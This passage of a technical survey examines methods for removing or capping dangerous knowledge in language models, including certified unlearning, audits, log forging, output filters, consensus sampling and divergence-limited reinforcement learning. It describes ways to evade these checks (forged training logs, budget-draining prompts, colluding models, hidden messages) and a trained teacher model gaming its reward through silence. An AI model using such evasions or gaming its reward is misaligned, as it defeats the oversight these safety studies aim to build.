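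Pr[unlearned model ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model ∈ R] + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. The number ε bounds how many times likelier any kind of model may become, and δ is a small probability added on top. When both are zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

Suppose 1% of retraining runs would produce a model able to give a working recipe for a toxin. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, at most about 1.2% of unlearning runs would produce one. R could also be the set of models that give the recipe after an attacker has fine-tuned them on some other dataset, so the unlearning guarantee still holds when the weights are public, and near access-freeness offers no comparable guarantee.

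This guarantee applies to the forget set as a whole, so, unlike in differential privacy, the permitted factor does not grow with the number of documents. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a model trained with differential privacy already satisfies the condition for one deleted record. However, its guarantee is too weak for a whole field.

### Which methods can certify it

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) report in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* that most methods with a proof need a convex loss or a unique best solution. A convex loss has no separate valleys in which training could settle. Neural networks do not have a convex loss, and only a handful of recent methods have proofs that cover them. One is model clipping, which repeatedly adds random noise to the weights while keeping them within a fixed distance of zero, and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Another, rewind-to-delete,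 adds calibrated noise at the end, but its proof covers only training in which every step uses the whole dataset, whereas language models train on small batches.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also built an audit. They pick some candidate batches of data at random, train a model on these and the retain set, unlearn the chosen batches, and then try to work out from the final model which ones they picked. If unlearning were perfect, they could do no better than chance. The more often they guess correctly, the higher the lower bound they can place on ε with 95% confidence. They ran the audit on a small image classifier and, for the methods without a valid certificate, on a small model of Shakespeare's text.

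| Method | Proof | Lower bound on ε, images | Lower bound on ε, Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model clipping | Valid for neural networks | About 0 | Not tested |
| Hessian-based update | Valid only for convex losses | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | None | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | None | 79.5 | 0.17 |

The image results are for randomly chosen forget sets. An ε of 80 permits a factor of about 10^35, which is too large to be a useful limit. The Hessian-based method, which uses the curvature of the error surface, has a published certificate but did worst on images because the network violates the proof's assumption. A developer could therefore cite a valid theorem for a model it does not cover.

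A high figure can refute a claim of unlearning, but a low one cannot confirm it, because the audit can miss a great deal. The audit also returned about zero for model clipping when the certificate allowed an ε of 100,000.

### The order of training

Developers of large models mostly use methods that need less compute but provide no certificates. Yu and colleagues study what they call local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set. A gradient shows how to change the weights to reduce the error, and gradient ascent makes the opposite change to increase it. Local methods are attractive because they never revisit the retain set, which may contain trillions of words.

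Developers train modern language models in stages, for example on general text, then on following instructions, then on refusing dangerous requests. Yu and colleagues asked whether a local method can still reach the retrained model without information about the order of these stages. Their theorem concerns a simple case, linear regression with two datasets, A and B. At each stage, the model minimises its squared error on one dataset plus a penalty for moving away from its starting weights. One model trains on A and then B, and the other trains on B and then A. Both have many more parameters than necessary, so many different sets of weights give nearly the same predictions, and the training order affects which set each model reaches.

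Both models then undergo the same gradient ascent on the same forget set. With squared error, the size of each push is proportional to the model's current error, so any difference between the models compounds. If Δ₀ is the difference between their weights before unlearning, the difference after t steps is

Δₜ = (I + M)^t × Δ₀

Here I is the identity matrix, and M depends on the step size and the inputs in the forget set. Any part of the difference that has no effect on predictions for the forget set stays as it was, while the rest grows at every step. Yu and colleagues prove that, after enough steps, the average squared distance between the two models' predictions on a test set is at least

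C × (1 + ρ)^(2t)

where C and ρ are positive constants set by the data and the step size. If ρ is 0.1, the lower bound on the typical gap in predictions becomes about 117 times as large over 50 steps.

Two models that are more than 2 apart can't both be within a distance of 1 of the same target. The theorem guarantees that, for any tolerance, at least one model will eventually be farther from the target than the tolerance allows.

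A developer could retrain without the forget set in either order, which could give two targets instead of one. Even then, at least one of the unlearned models must end up far from its own target, because the distance between the models grows without limit during unlearning while the distance between the two fixed targets stays the same.

A stronger objection is that developers stop after a few steps because long runs of gradient ascent wreck a model. The theorem doesn't establish how soon the gap becomes serious in a language model, so Yu and colleagues tested this.

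### Tests on language models

Yu and colleagues took five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on four datasets: general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set. They trained four versions of each model, placing the refusals first, second, third or last and keeping the other stages in the same order. They then applied gradient ascent and two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO, to every version.

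Versions that had seen the same data diverged within a few steps. The change in accuracy that unlearning caused on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, differed by over 20 percentage points between training orders. This was true even for the 13- and 14-billion-parameter models, which Yu and colleagues unlearned at a lower learning rate. In two of the Llama models, versions that started with nearly identical predictions also diverged, so an auditor could not have inferred the outcome from those predictions.

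Unlearning was usually slowest when the model had only just learned the forget set. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the refusals by 14.9 when they had come first in training and by 2.9 when they had come last. The last position gave the slowest unlearning in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. (The paper's text mentions only one exception, but its results contain two.)

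The training order also affected whether a model lost an idea or only one way of expressing it. In a smaller experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned a refusal and two differently worded compliant openings for each of 40 unsafe prompts. Yu and colleagues then had the model unlearn one of the compliant wordings. In four of the six training orders, only that wording became less likely. In the other two, which had both started with the targeted wording, both compliant wordings became less likely. A developer who tested only the targeted wording would have counted all six as successes.

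These experiments show that the versions diverge, but they do not measure how far any version is from a retrained model. The forget set was also a recent fine-tuning dataset, whereas a model learns much of its scientific knowledge in the first and longest stage of training. The results therefore show that local methods are unreliable, but not how large the error would be for dangerous knowledge.

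Yu and colleagues exclude three kinds of method from their result: those that use the retain set, those that prepare for unlearning during the original training (as SISA does), and certified methods that rely on stronger assumptions or access. They summarise the trade-off as a triangle, in which an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, ignoring the training history, and guaranteeing retrain equivalence.

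Zhao and colleagues show that, in linear regression, the retain set makes it possible to reach the retrained model exactly with a single Newton step, which uses the curvature of the error on that set. Because the error is quadratic, the step reaches the minimum from any starting point, so the order of training would not matter. The calculation often takes too much computation for large models, and outside linear regression it is only approximate.

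### Why the weights cannot prove removal

Even if a developer has a sound method, an outside auditor has to check that the developer used it. The definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning compares distributions of models, but an auditor usually receives only one model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that the auditor cannot tell from that model's weights whether the developer used the method.

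At each step of training a neural network, the algorithm averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and moves the weights accordingly. Different batches can have almost the same average. A dishonest developer can therefore go through the training log and replace every batch that contains a forbidden example with one that doesn't but produces nearly the same step. The new log describes a plausible training run without the example and ends at the same weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

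Researchers tested forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For each training step they wanted to forge, they drew many random batches from the remaining images and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about one in a million, and it stayed below one in 10,000 when they drew from only a sixtieth of the data. An auditor has to tolerate some error, because the same computation gives slightly different results on different hardware.

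If training with and without the forget set can produce the same weights, nobody can tell from the weights alone which happened. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure. This applies to certified methods too, since the certificate covers a model only if the developer ran the certified algorithm.

Later work suggests that forging is easier to detect than this implies if the auditor can see the training log. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove for a broad class of models that the share of possible examples able to imitate a given gradient approaches zero as the permitted error shrinks. A forger would therefore need unusual data, which a statistical test could flag. They also cite earlier findings that errors in forged batches are typically larger than those from ordinary randomness in training. The results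 differ mostly because Thudi and colleagues accepted a small error, which let them forge steps with ordinary images, while the proofs describe what happens as that error approaches zero. Neither result helps an auditor who has only the weights.

Cryptography might let a developer prove what it did without handing over the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that somebody ran a computation correctly without revealing its inputs. Such a proof must also cover how the developer selected the batches, because a forger can run every step correctly on batches chosen to deceive.

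Other researchers look for evidence in the model itself. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides these checks into behavioural ones, which examine a model's responses, and parametric ones, which examine its internals. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) show that a provider can pass behavioural checks without removing anything from the model's internal representations, and propose comparing those representations before and after unlearning. The comparison can expose a provider that did nothing, but a change in the representations does not show that the new model matches a retrained one.

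### Removing examples or removing a subject

So far, the forget set has been a known list of examples. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have used "unlearning" for two different problems. They propose "untraining" for removing the influence of the listed examples, and would keep "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. Yoon and colleagues would instead use "unlearning" for the first problem.

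The two problems have different reference models. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 documents about making a toxin and the developer has found 300 of them. The reference for untraining is a model trained on the other 9,700, which probably has almost as much knowledge of the subject as the original. The reference for unlearning in the new sense is a model trained on none of the 10,000. If the developer found all 10,000, the two references would be the same.

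Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes in which circles are common and stars are rare. After a developer untrains two circles and a star, the model still recognises the circles because it learned from many others, but it gets the star wrong. Untraining therefore works best on rare, memorised material and has little effect on knowledge that many documents share.

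A common check on untraining is a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether particular examples were in the training data. If only 300 of 10,000 documents are known, a model could pass this test on all 300 and still retain everything it learned from the other 9,700. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted data in which methods built for untraining failed catastrophically when researchers had found only part of the corruption.

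Their broader definition is deliberately a sketch. It assumes that a well-defined set of examples carries the behaviour, but in practice nobody may be able to list them all, and a partial list does not determine the full set. The definition excludes general abilities that a model could learn from many kinds of data, and some dangerous abilities may be of this type. Planning a laboratory procedure, for instance, draws on skills that a model could pick up from ordinary chemistry, engineering and troubleshooting texts.

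### What a retrained model can still work out

Even a model that perfectly matches the retrained model may retain the supposedly removed fact, because the retrained model may have learned it too. The simplest reason, given by Yoon and colleagues, is that the retain set may contain duplicates, paraphrases or independent accounts of the same information. They argue that a correctly unlearned model should then still be able to answer, since nobody asked to remove that data.

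A model can also produce a fact that no retained document states, as with the phone number in the example from Bogen and colleagues. Yoon and colleagues use the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" to show how hard it is to define the limits of a fact. Suppose a developer deletes every document that says this but keeps one that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and another that places it in the capital of France. A model trained on the remaining documents can combine these two premises to recover the deleted fact. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove one of the premises, even though neither is objectionable on its own.

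Similarly, a developer might remove every description of how to make a particular toxin but keep chemistry textbooks on the reactions involved, papers on related compounds and general material that teaches the model to reason. The better the retrained model reasons, the more of the missing procedure it may be able to reconstruct, and retrain equivalence requires the unlearned model to be about as good at this. Adding the textbooks to the forget set would weaken the retrained model, but would also remove chemistry that students and doctors need.

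The same standard can require a developer to remove useful abilities. Yoon and colleagues describe a model that improved at mathematics by training on another company's worked solutions without permission. If a model retrained without those solutions would lack the improvement, the unlearned model must lose it too, even on problems the solutions never covered, so refusing to discuss the original problems would not be enough.

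A company that has to honour a deletion request can accept a model retrained without the deleted data, even if the model can still work out the answer, because those data no longer contribute to it. But if a regulator is trying to stop people from obtaining a toxin, the answer is just as dangerous whichever documents it came from. Yoon and colleagues treat a requirement to withhold information that the model could learn from permitted data as a policy on behaviour, which needs its own tests. The regulator would have to find out what the retrained model can do before accepting it as a reference.

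## Experiments that tie a model's outputs to a reference

A developer who cannot retrain a large model can still compare its answers with a reference model's before anyone sees them. Researchers have tested three such methods, all of which draw on near access-freeness, a limit on output probabilities that came from copyright research. The tests covered chatbots that stray off topic, the copying of novels, and messages hidden in images. They were not designed to measure dangerous knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about capping it.

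### A guide that knows one subject

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents VALID, a method meant to keep a chatbot on its subject even when a user attacks it. The paper's example is a health chatbot that a user tricks into explaining tax fraud. VALID pairs a large general model, L, with a small guide model, G, whose training text covers only the permitted subject.

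L first writes a complete answer y to the prompt x. VALID then divides L's probability for that answer by G's, takes the logarithm, and spreads the result over the N tokens (fragments of text) in the answer. If the log ratio is at most k bits per token, the user receives the answer. Otherwise L tries again, and after T failed attempts the system declines to answer. An answer that passes must satisfy L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), and it has at most T chances to appear, so

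P(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

G never receives the prompt, so the user's input cannot change the right-hand side, and the bound holds for every possible prompt. Unlike near access-freeness, the bound therefore also restricts copying text that the user pasted into the prompt.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with two answers that have the same probability per token under L. The table uses a threshold of k = 2 bits for both.

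| | On the subject | Off the subject |
|---|---|---|
| L's probability per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| G's probability per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Log ratio per token | 1 bit | 3.3 bits |
| Result at k = 2 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Bound for 10 tokens and one attempt | 10^-7 | 10^-14 |

L's chance of writing either 10-token answer is 10^-10, so the bound does not restrict the first answer but caps the chance of the second at a ten-thousandth of L's. The log ratio must be divided by length because it grows with every token. A fixed limit of 20 bits for the whole answer would reject the on-subject text once it passed 20 tokens, yet accept the off-subject text if it had 6 tokens or fewer.

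If an attacker orders L to repeat a forbidden sentence, that sentence becomes very likely under L, which raises the ratio and causes a rejection. To get the sentence past the test, the attacker needs a prompt that makes L unlikely to write it.

Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The large models had 2 billion parameters in the first two tests and 8 billion in the third, and the guides had 34 million to 184 million. The off-subject texts included film reviews, general-knowledge questions and an old Bible, whose language is close to Shakespeare's. When k was set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-subject texts, in every test 95% of the off-subject texts had a bound below 10^-10. In the medical test, the median bound was about 10^24 times lower than L's probability of writing the same text after an ordinary prompt,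 and the medians in the other two tests were even lower.

A developer would more likely fix the bound first and then see how many good answers the system rejects. To keep the bound below 10^-5 for every off-subject text in the medical test with a single attempt, the system had to reject 15% of on-subject answers. Emde and colleagues also estimated the effect on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. They counted a question as answered correctly only if L chose the right option and VALID would have accepted the full written answer.

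| Bound on each off-subject text | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10^-5 | 66.7% |
| 10^-10 | 47.7% |

Allowing more attempts recovers some of the rejected answers but raises the bound proportionally. The guide is so small that it adds little computation, but it is too weak to replace L.

Each certificate covers only one exact text, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to suppress an idea. An idea can be worded in an enormous number of ways, and limiting it would mean adding up the bounds on all of them, which Emde and colleagues consider intractable. The summed bound could also be far weaker than the individual bounds. For answers of 100 tokens at k = 2, the factor 2^(kN) is about 10^60, so the sum sets a limit only if the guide's total chance of expressing the idea, in any wording, is below 10^-60.

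Hiding the prompt from the guide also has a drawback. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer to a question about filing taxes, so a tax chatbot's guide may accept it as an answer to how often one should shower.

### A budget for every token

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, apply the limit to each token as the system writes it. They combine a "risky" model, whose training data may include copyrighted books, with a "safe" model that learned only from public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the method looks for the probabilities closest to the risky model's that stay within a divergence budget of the safe model's. The solution is a weighted geometric mean, which the method rescales to sum to 1:

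p(token) ∝ p_safe(token)^w × p_risky(token)^(1−w)

The weight w ranges from 0, which uses only the risky model, to 1, which uses only the safe model. A short numerical search finds the smallest w that meets the budget. Suppose the next word of a memorised sentence has a probability of 99% under the risky model and 1% under the safe one. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, equal weights give the memorised word a probability of 50%, and the step uses about 2.3 bits of the budget.

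The user sets an allowance per token. Where the two models agree, a token uses almost none of its allowance, and the method saves the rest for later tokens. The method can also start an answer with a debt. To set the debt, it compares the two models' probabilities for the prompt and averages the five largest log ratios in the risky model's favour. The opening of a famous novel produces large ratios, because the risky model has memorised it and the safe model has not. With an allowance of 1 per token and a debt of 3, the first three tokens come from the safe model alone, and the fourth has a budget of 1. He and colleagues added this prefix debt after finding that copying clusters at the beginning of a continuation.

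The two models must divide text into the same tokens, but the strongest openly licensed models use their own vocabularies. He et al. therefore trained TinyComma 1.8B on 169.5 billion tokens of openly licensed text, using the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1. For other pairs, they wrote a version of the method that works one byte at a time. They tested six pairs, combining TinyComma and the larger Comma 7B with each of three risky models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout.

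They prompted each pair with passages from 16 novels still under copyright and measured the overlap with the originals in six ways. Even the safe model overlaps a little, since any fluent English shares some phrases with a novel, so the useful measure is how much of the gap in overlap between the risky and safe models the method closes. The method closed up to 75% of it while keeping fluency and factual accuracy close to the risky model's. TinyComma is so small compared with Llama 3.1 70B that the pair ran only about 1.1 times slower than Llama alone.

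### Average and worst-case budgets

Anchored Decoding uses the weaker form of near access-freeness, which limits only the average log ratio. Suppose the reference produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the budget for a whole answer is 3 bits. A worst-case limit would let the capped system produce that answer up to eight times in a million, while an average limit would let it do so more than 18% of the time, because the remaining answers are slightly less likely than under the reference and lower the average.

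He and colleagues chose the average because courts judge copying by overall similarity, and a worst-case rule would be stricter than the law requires. They also derived a worst-case version, which caps each token's probability at a fixed multiple of the safe model's. It gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency, but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy. A safety cap would need the worst-case version, because one correct recipe can be enough to cause harm.

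The budgets were also large compared with the information in a short fact. The smallest budget they tried was 0.1 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or 20 nats over a 200-token answer. If the two models agree on the first 100 tokens and the prompt incurs no debt, the bank holds about 10 nats, which is enough to make a word with a 1-in-22,000 chance nearly certain. A user could try to build up this balance by asking for a long, uncontroversial introduction before the answer.

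### Agreement among several models

Both methods require somebody to decide in advance which model is safe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume only that some number s of a group of models are safe, without knowing which. They are concerned with harm that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture. Comparing the probabilities that different models assign to the picture can reveal the message, since a model that hides messages gives its own picture a much higher probability than the other models do.

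In each round, the algorithm picks one model at random, draws an answer from it and computes every model's probability for that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all of them. With three models and s = 2, it always accepts an answer that has a probability of 0.01 under all three, but accepts one with probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.5 only 0.6% of the time. If it accepts no answer in R rounds, it abstains.

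Kalai and colleagues proved that, for any definition of "unsafe", the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. Suppose three models have risks of 10^-6, 3 × 10^-6 and 0.5. With s = 2 and R = 10, the safest two average 2 × 10^-6, so the combined risk is at most 2 × 10^-5, or one in 50,000. Picking a model at random would give an unsafe output about one time in six. But if the second model's risk were also 0.5, the safest two would average about 0.25, and the bound would be about 2.5, which doesn't limit the risk because a probability can't exceed 1.

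The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes abstains. It does so with probability (1 − Z)^R, where R is the number of rounds and Z is the chance of accepting something in a given round. Z depends on how much the models' probabilities overlap. If two safe models out of three overlap by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, and the algorithm abstains at most 35% of the time when R is 10. For long answers, independently trained models can have almost no overlap, because small differences in style compound with each token. Kalai and colleagues regard this as a central limitation. They expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas, and suggest training models to stay close to a small, trusted one.

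Their image experiment avoided this difficulty. Two of its three sources were the same ordinary image model, and the third used that model to hide a 20-digit card number in each picture. In 30 trials at each setting from R = 1 to R = 4, the algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number, and its abstention rate fell from 37% to zero over that range. With so few trials, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%. Two identical sources overlap completely, so the low abstention rate does not show how often the algorithm would abstain with models from different developers.

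This method is attractive for a knowledge cap because the unsafe models can add very little to what the safe ones would have produced. Kalai and colleagues show that the unsafe models can influence each response by at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is about 3.5 bits at R = 10. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so leakage can accumulate over many prompts. The limit also requires enough of the models to lack the dangerous knowledge, which is doubtful if they all learned from the same websites.

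### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that always answers. It keeps the rejected candidates and, if all R rounds fail, shortlists those that came closest to acceptance. From the shortlist it returns the one with the most support from the models that rate it highest. This adds a term to the risk:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

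Here ρ is the chance that this last step returns something unsafe. The paper treats the second term as negligible when R is large, but that depends on the overlap. If Z is 0.001 and R is 10, the last step produces 99% of the answers, and the guarantee is little better than ρ. The last step also tends to favour whichever answer a single model rates most highly when no candidate has much support from a second model. An attacker who controls a model can make it rate a chosen answer that highly.

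The experiments simulated groups of safe and attacker-controlled models and recorded which kind produced each final answer. The paper reports the shares of safe answers and abstentions. In the remaining cases, an unsafe model produced the answer.

| Setting and method | From safe models | No answer | From unsafe models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority, original | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Safe majority, variant | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
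| Colluding unsafe models, original | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Colluding unsafe models, variant | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The variant delivers an answer from an unsafe model about twice as often per request, even though a larger share of the answers users receive comes from safe models. The paper concludes that the variant is much safer, but a cap on dangerous knowledge has to be judged by harmful answers per request, and by that measure abstaining was the safer policy.

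### When the reference is an imitation

In all of these methods, the reference is a trained model, so a small divergence from it is reassuring only if the reference's own rare outputs are acceptable. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens in reinforcement learning when they are not. (The lead author is Michael Cohen, not the Cohen who defined clean-room protection.) Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn a high score, or reward. Developers often limit the system's divergence from an earlier model that imitates human text, on the theory that people would not do the worst things the system might try.

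The flaw is that training teaches an imitator to assign reasonable probabilities to what people do, but cannot make it rule out everything they would never do. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, and the imitator, having seen only a finite record, assigns it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A system with a budget of 10 bits relative to the imitator can then take that action every time, even though this makes its divergence from the person infinite.

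The main theorem in the paper concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and favours the simpler ones. One explanation is that people behave as they always have, and another is that they will do so until some event that has never happened before, then pursue the reward by any means. The second takes a slightly longer program to describe, and each extra bit halves its initial weight. Both explanations make the same predictions until the event occurs, so no amount of earlier data can separate them. The imitator therefore always keeps some probability on the second, and a reward-seeking system can switch to it by diverging from the imitator once, by those extra bits.

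This amount does not depend on how long the system runs afterwards, so even a small allowance per token would eventually add up to it. More human data makes simple, unprecedented events rarer, but it helps very little because the safe budget grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues also tested a real language model, Mixtral, as a teacher talking to a student. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, and the teacher's total divergence from the original Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which was a dependable reward, and continuing the silence once it had begun added almost nothing to the divergence. A limit of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000, and the researchers doubt that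 even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who behaves this way. Silences were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total limit. The researchers recommend that developers track the total divergence rather than the average per token.

The experiment confirms only part of the theory. The teacher exploited a simple pattern that the imitator had not ruled out, but it did not wait for an unprecedented event. The resulting behavior was rude rather than dangerous. The experiment is still relevant to a knowledge cap because a system or user could likewise use the whole budget on one fact that the reference would rarely guess.

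They propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation assigns to it, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If a system stays within a given budget of this imitator, then with high probability it is also within that budget of the trusted person. They summarise this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and they hesitate to endorse using a handful of models instead where a catastrophe is possible.

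In a LessWrong thread also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter argued that any such limit works only until somebody wants a system to do what people cannot. Another doubted that extending "normal behaviour" to new situations is harder than extending a reward. The first reply was that people can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken the same steps towards it themselves. A commenter also suggested comparing the system with its reference at several scales, for example by checking summaries as well as individual tokens, since strange behaviour that incurs little penalty per token may look strange in summary. The commenter noted that somebody would have to test this.

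### A reference that is both ignorant and useful

Copyright protects wording but not facts, so He and colleagues count it as a success when their method lets facts through. They asked TinyComma for biographies, and 9% of its claims were correct. When they paired it with Llama 3.1 70B, the best setting that closed at least 75% of the copying gap raised this to 53%. The other five pairs reached between 48% and 56%, against 9% or 16% for their safe models alone. These results would be failures for a knowledge cap, because the capped system was far more accurate than its reference. The test covered biographies rather than toxin recipes, but the same budget would apply to both.

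VALID can keep a bank's chatbot away from chemistry because the bank's guide need not be trained on any. A biologist's assistant is harder to cap because the dangerous material is also biology. The natural guide would be a model trained on all of biology except the dangerous part, and it would predict most of a forbidden protocol well. Suppose a protocol has 200 tokens, and the guide's log-probability is lower than L's by 1 bit on 195 of them and by 13 bits on each of the 5 decisive ones. The guide then gives each decisive token a probability about 8,000 times lower than L does, but the average gap is only 1.3 bits per token, so the protocol passes at k = 2. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a guide may fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings.

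A larger and better reference would solve some of these problems, but it would also reduce the need for a cap. If a developer had a model that lacked knowledge of one dangerous field and was otherwise as good as its best system, it could simply release that model. The methods are worth using when the reference is weaker. The budget must then be large enough to allow the stronger model's extra ability, and it does not distinguish a better explanation of photosynthesis from a better explanation of a toxin.

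A knowledge cap also requires that the reference not gain the knowledge it is supposed to lack. In the medical test, Emde and colleagues fine-tuned the guide on the large model's answers to the training questions. This does no harm when the aim is to stay on the subject of medicine. In a knowledge cap, the same step could teach the reference the excluded knowledge, which would loosen the cap even if k stayed the same.

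VALID is easier to audit than unlearning, where an inspector cannot prove from the final weights what the developer did. An inspector who has both models and a log of prompts and answers can recompute the log ratio of every answer that VALID released and check whether the developer applied the stated threshold to those answers. The inspector would still have to establish that the log is complete and that the guide's training data were clean.

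All three methods leave the dangerous knowledge in the large model's weights, so they protect only models that a developer keeps on its own servers.

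## Experiments that remove knowledge from the weights

If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the knowledge has to be missing from them. Some researchers try to remove the knowledge from a trained model, while others train models that never acquire it.

### The benchmarks of 2024

Much of this research uses three benchmarks that appeared in 2024. One of them, TOFU, consists of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. No model can have been trained on these authors before the experiment, so the reference takes little compute to build. Researchers fine-tune one model on every author, make it unlearn 5% or 10% of them, and compare it with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. *UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) describes the scoring, in which a statistical test compares the two models' answers and the unlearned model counts as indistinguishable from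 the reference if the p-value is above 0.05. This is a lenient form of retrain equivalence, because the test can miss a real difference when it has little data, and 5% of the authors account for only 200 questions.

MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. It also compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, measuring how much of the text each model copies, how well each answers questions about it, and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data.

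WMDP sets an absolute target instead. Its hazard questions have four options, so developers aim for about 25%, the score from guessing. That can be much stricter than a relative cap, because a retrained model usually does better than chance. Suriyakumar and colleagues obtained these scores, out of 100, on the MUSE news articles:

| Model | Copying of forget set | Questions on forget set | Questions on retain set |
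|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 21.0 | 38.1 | 46.2 |
| UCD | 20.5 | 36.4 | 43.9 |
| NPO with retain data | 1.0 | 28.8 | 34.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The retrained model answers many questions about articles it never read. Gradient ascent scores lowest on the forget set, but only because it destroyed the model. UCD, the method Suriyakumar and colleagues propose, comes closest to the reference. It adjusts the outputs without changing the weights.

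WMDP scores are also hard to interpret. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest option gives 46% on the biology questions, while their own model, trained on unfiltered text, scored only about 50%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

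Newer methods come closer to retrained models. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) suppressed only the most informative tokens in a text, such as names and dates, and trained the model to leave the rest unchanged. They tested this on Hubble, a benchmark for which researchers pretrained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without the test material. On Hubble's section about named people and things, the score for verbatim recall fell from 1.000 to 0.113, compared with 0.119 for the retrained model, with almost no loss of general knowledge. On the MUSE news articles, the method also matched the retrained model's copying score, but its score for knowledge of the retain set fell to 0.389, compared with 0.550 for the retrained model.

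These comparisons are only as reliable as the reference model. Suriyakumar and colleagues left out the Harry Potter part of MUSE because they used Llama 2, and a clean reference for it would require pretraining from scratch. Hu and colleagues ran that part with the benchmark's reference. If the underlying model had already been trained on the novels, that reference retains knowledge of them, and a method can match it without removing much.

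### What further training brings back

The scores above are for a model as released. In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the model and measure how quickly the missing knowledge returns. Anyone with enough data can teach a model a new subject, so the retrained model is the right reference here too. If the unlearned model learns the subject much faster than the retrained model, it probably kept some of the knowledge.

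In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had two 3-billion-parameter models unlearn facts about celebrities until the models scored 0% on those facts. They then fine-tuned the models on a tenth of the facts and tested them on others. Across six standard unlearning methods, the Llama model's score rose to between 18% and 68%, compared with 92% before unlearning. Even fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, unrelated to the facts, raised it to between 14% and 33%. Lucky guesses might explain the lowest scores, but the highest are hard to explain unless the model had kept the facts.

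Yang and colleagues also measured how much each neuron contributed to the right answers. Unlearning mostly strengthened neurons that worked against those answers, rather than weakening the ones that supported them. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty to prevent this, the Llama model recovered only about 15% after harmful retraining and 13% after harmless retraining.

### Copying an ideal model

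In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether these failures occur because the methods push the model away from certain answers without showing it what an ignorant model would say. They gave the model a perfect example to copy.

The experiments used models small enough to retrain. In the language experiment, a 100-million-parameter model was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, the language to be removed. The ideal model had the same design but was trained only on the English. In the arithmetic experiment, a 300-million-parameter model learned all four operations, while the ideal model learned only addition and subtraction.

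Lee and colleagues then used distillation, training the knowledgeable model to reproduce the ideal model's output probabilities on both permitted and forbidden material. The divergence between the two models fell almost to zero, so comparing their answers would have suggested that the unlearning had succeeded. As a control, the researchers also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same ideal model.

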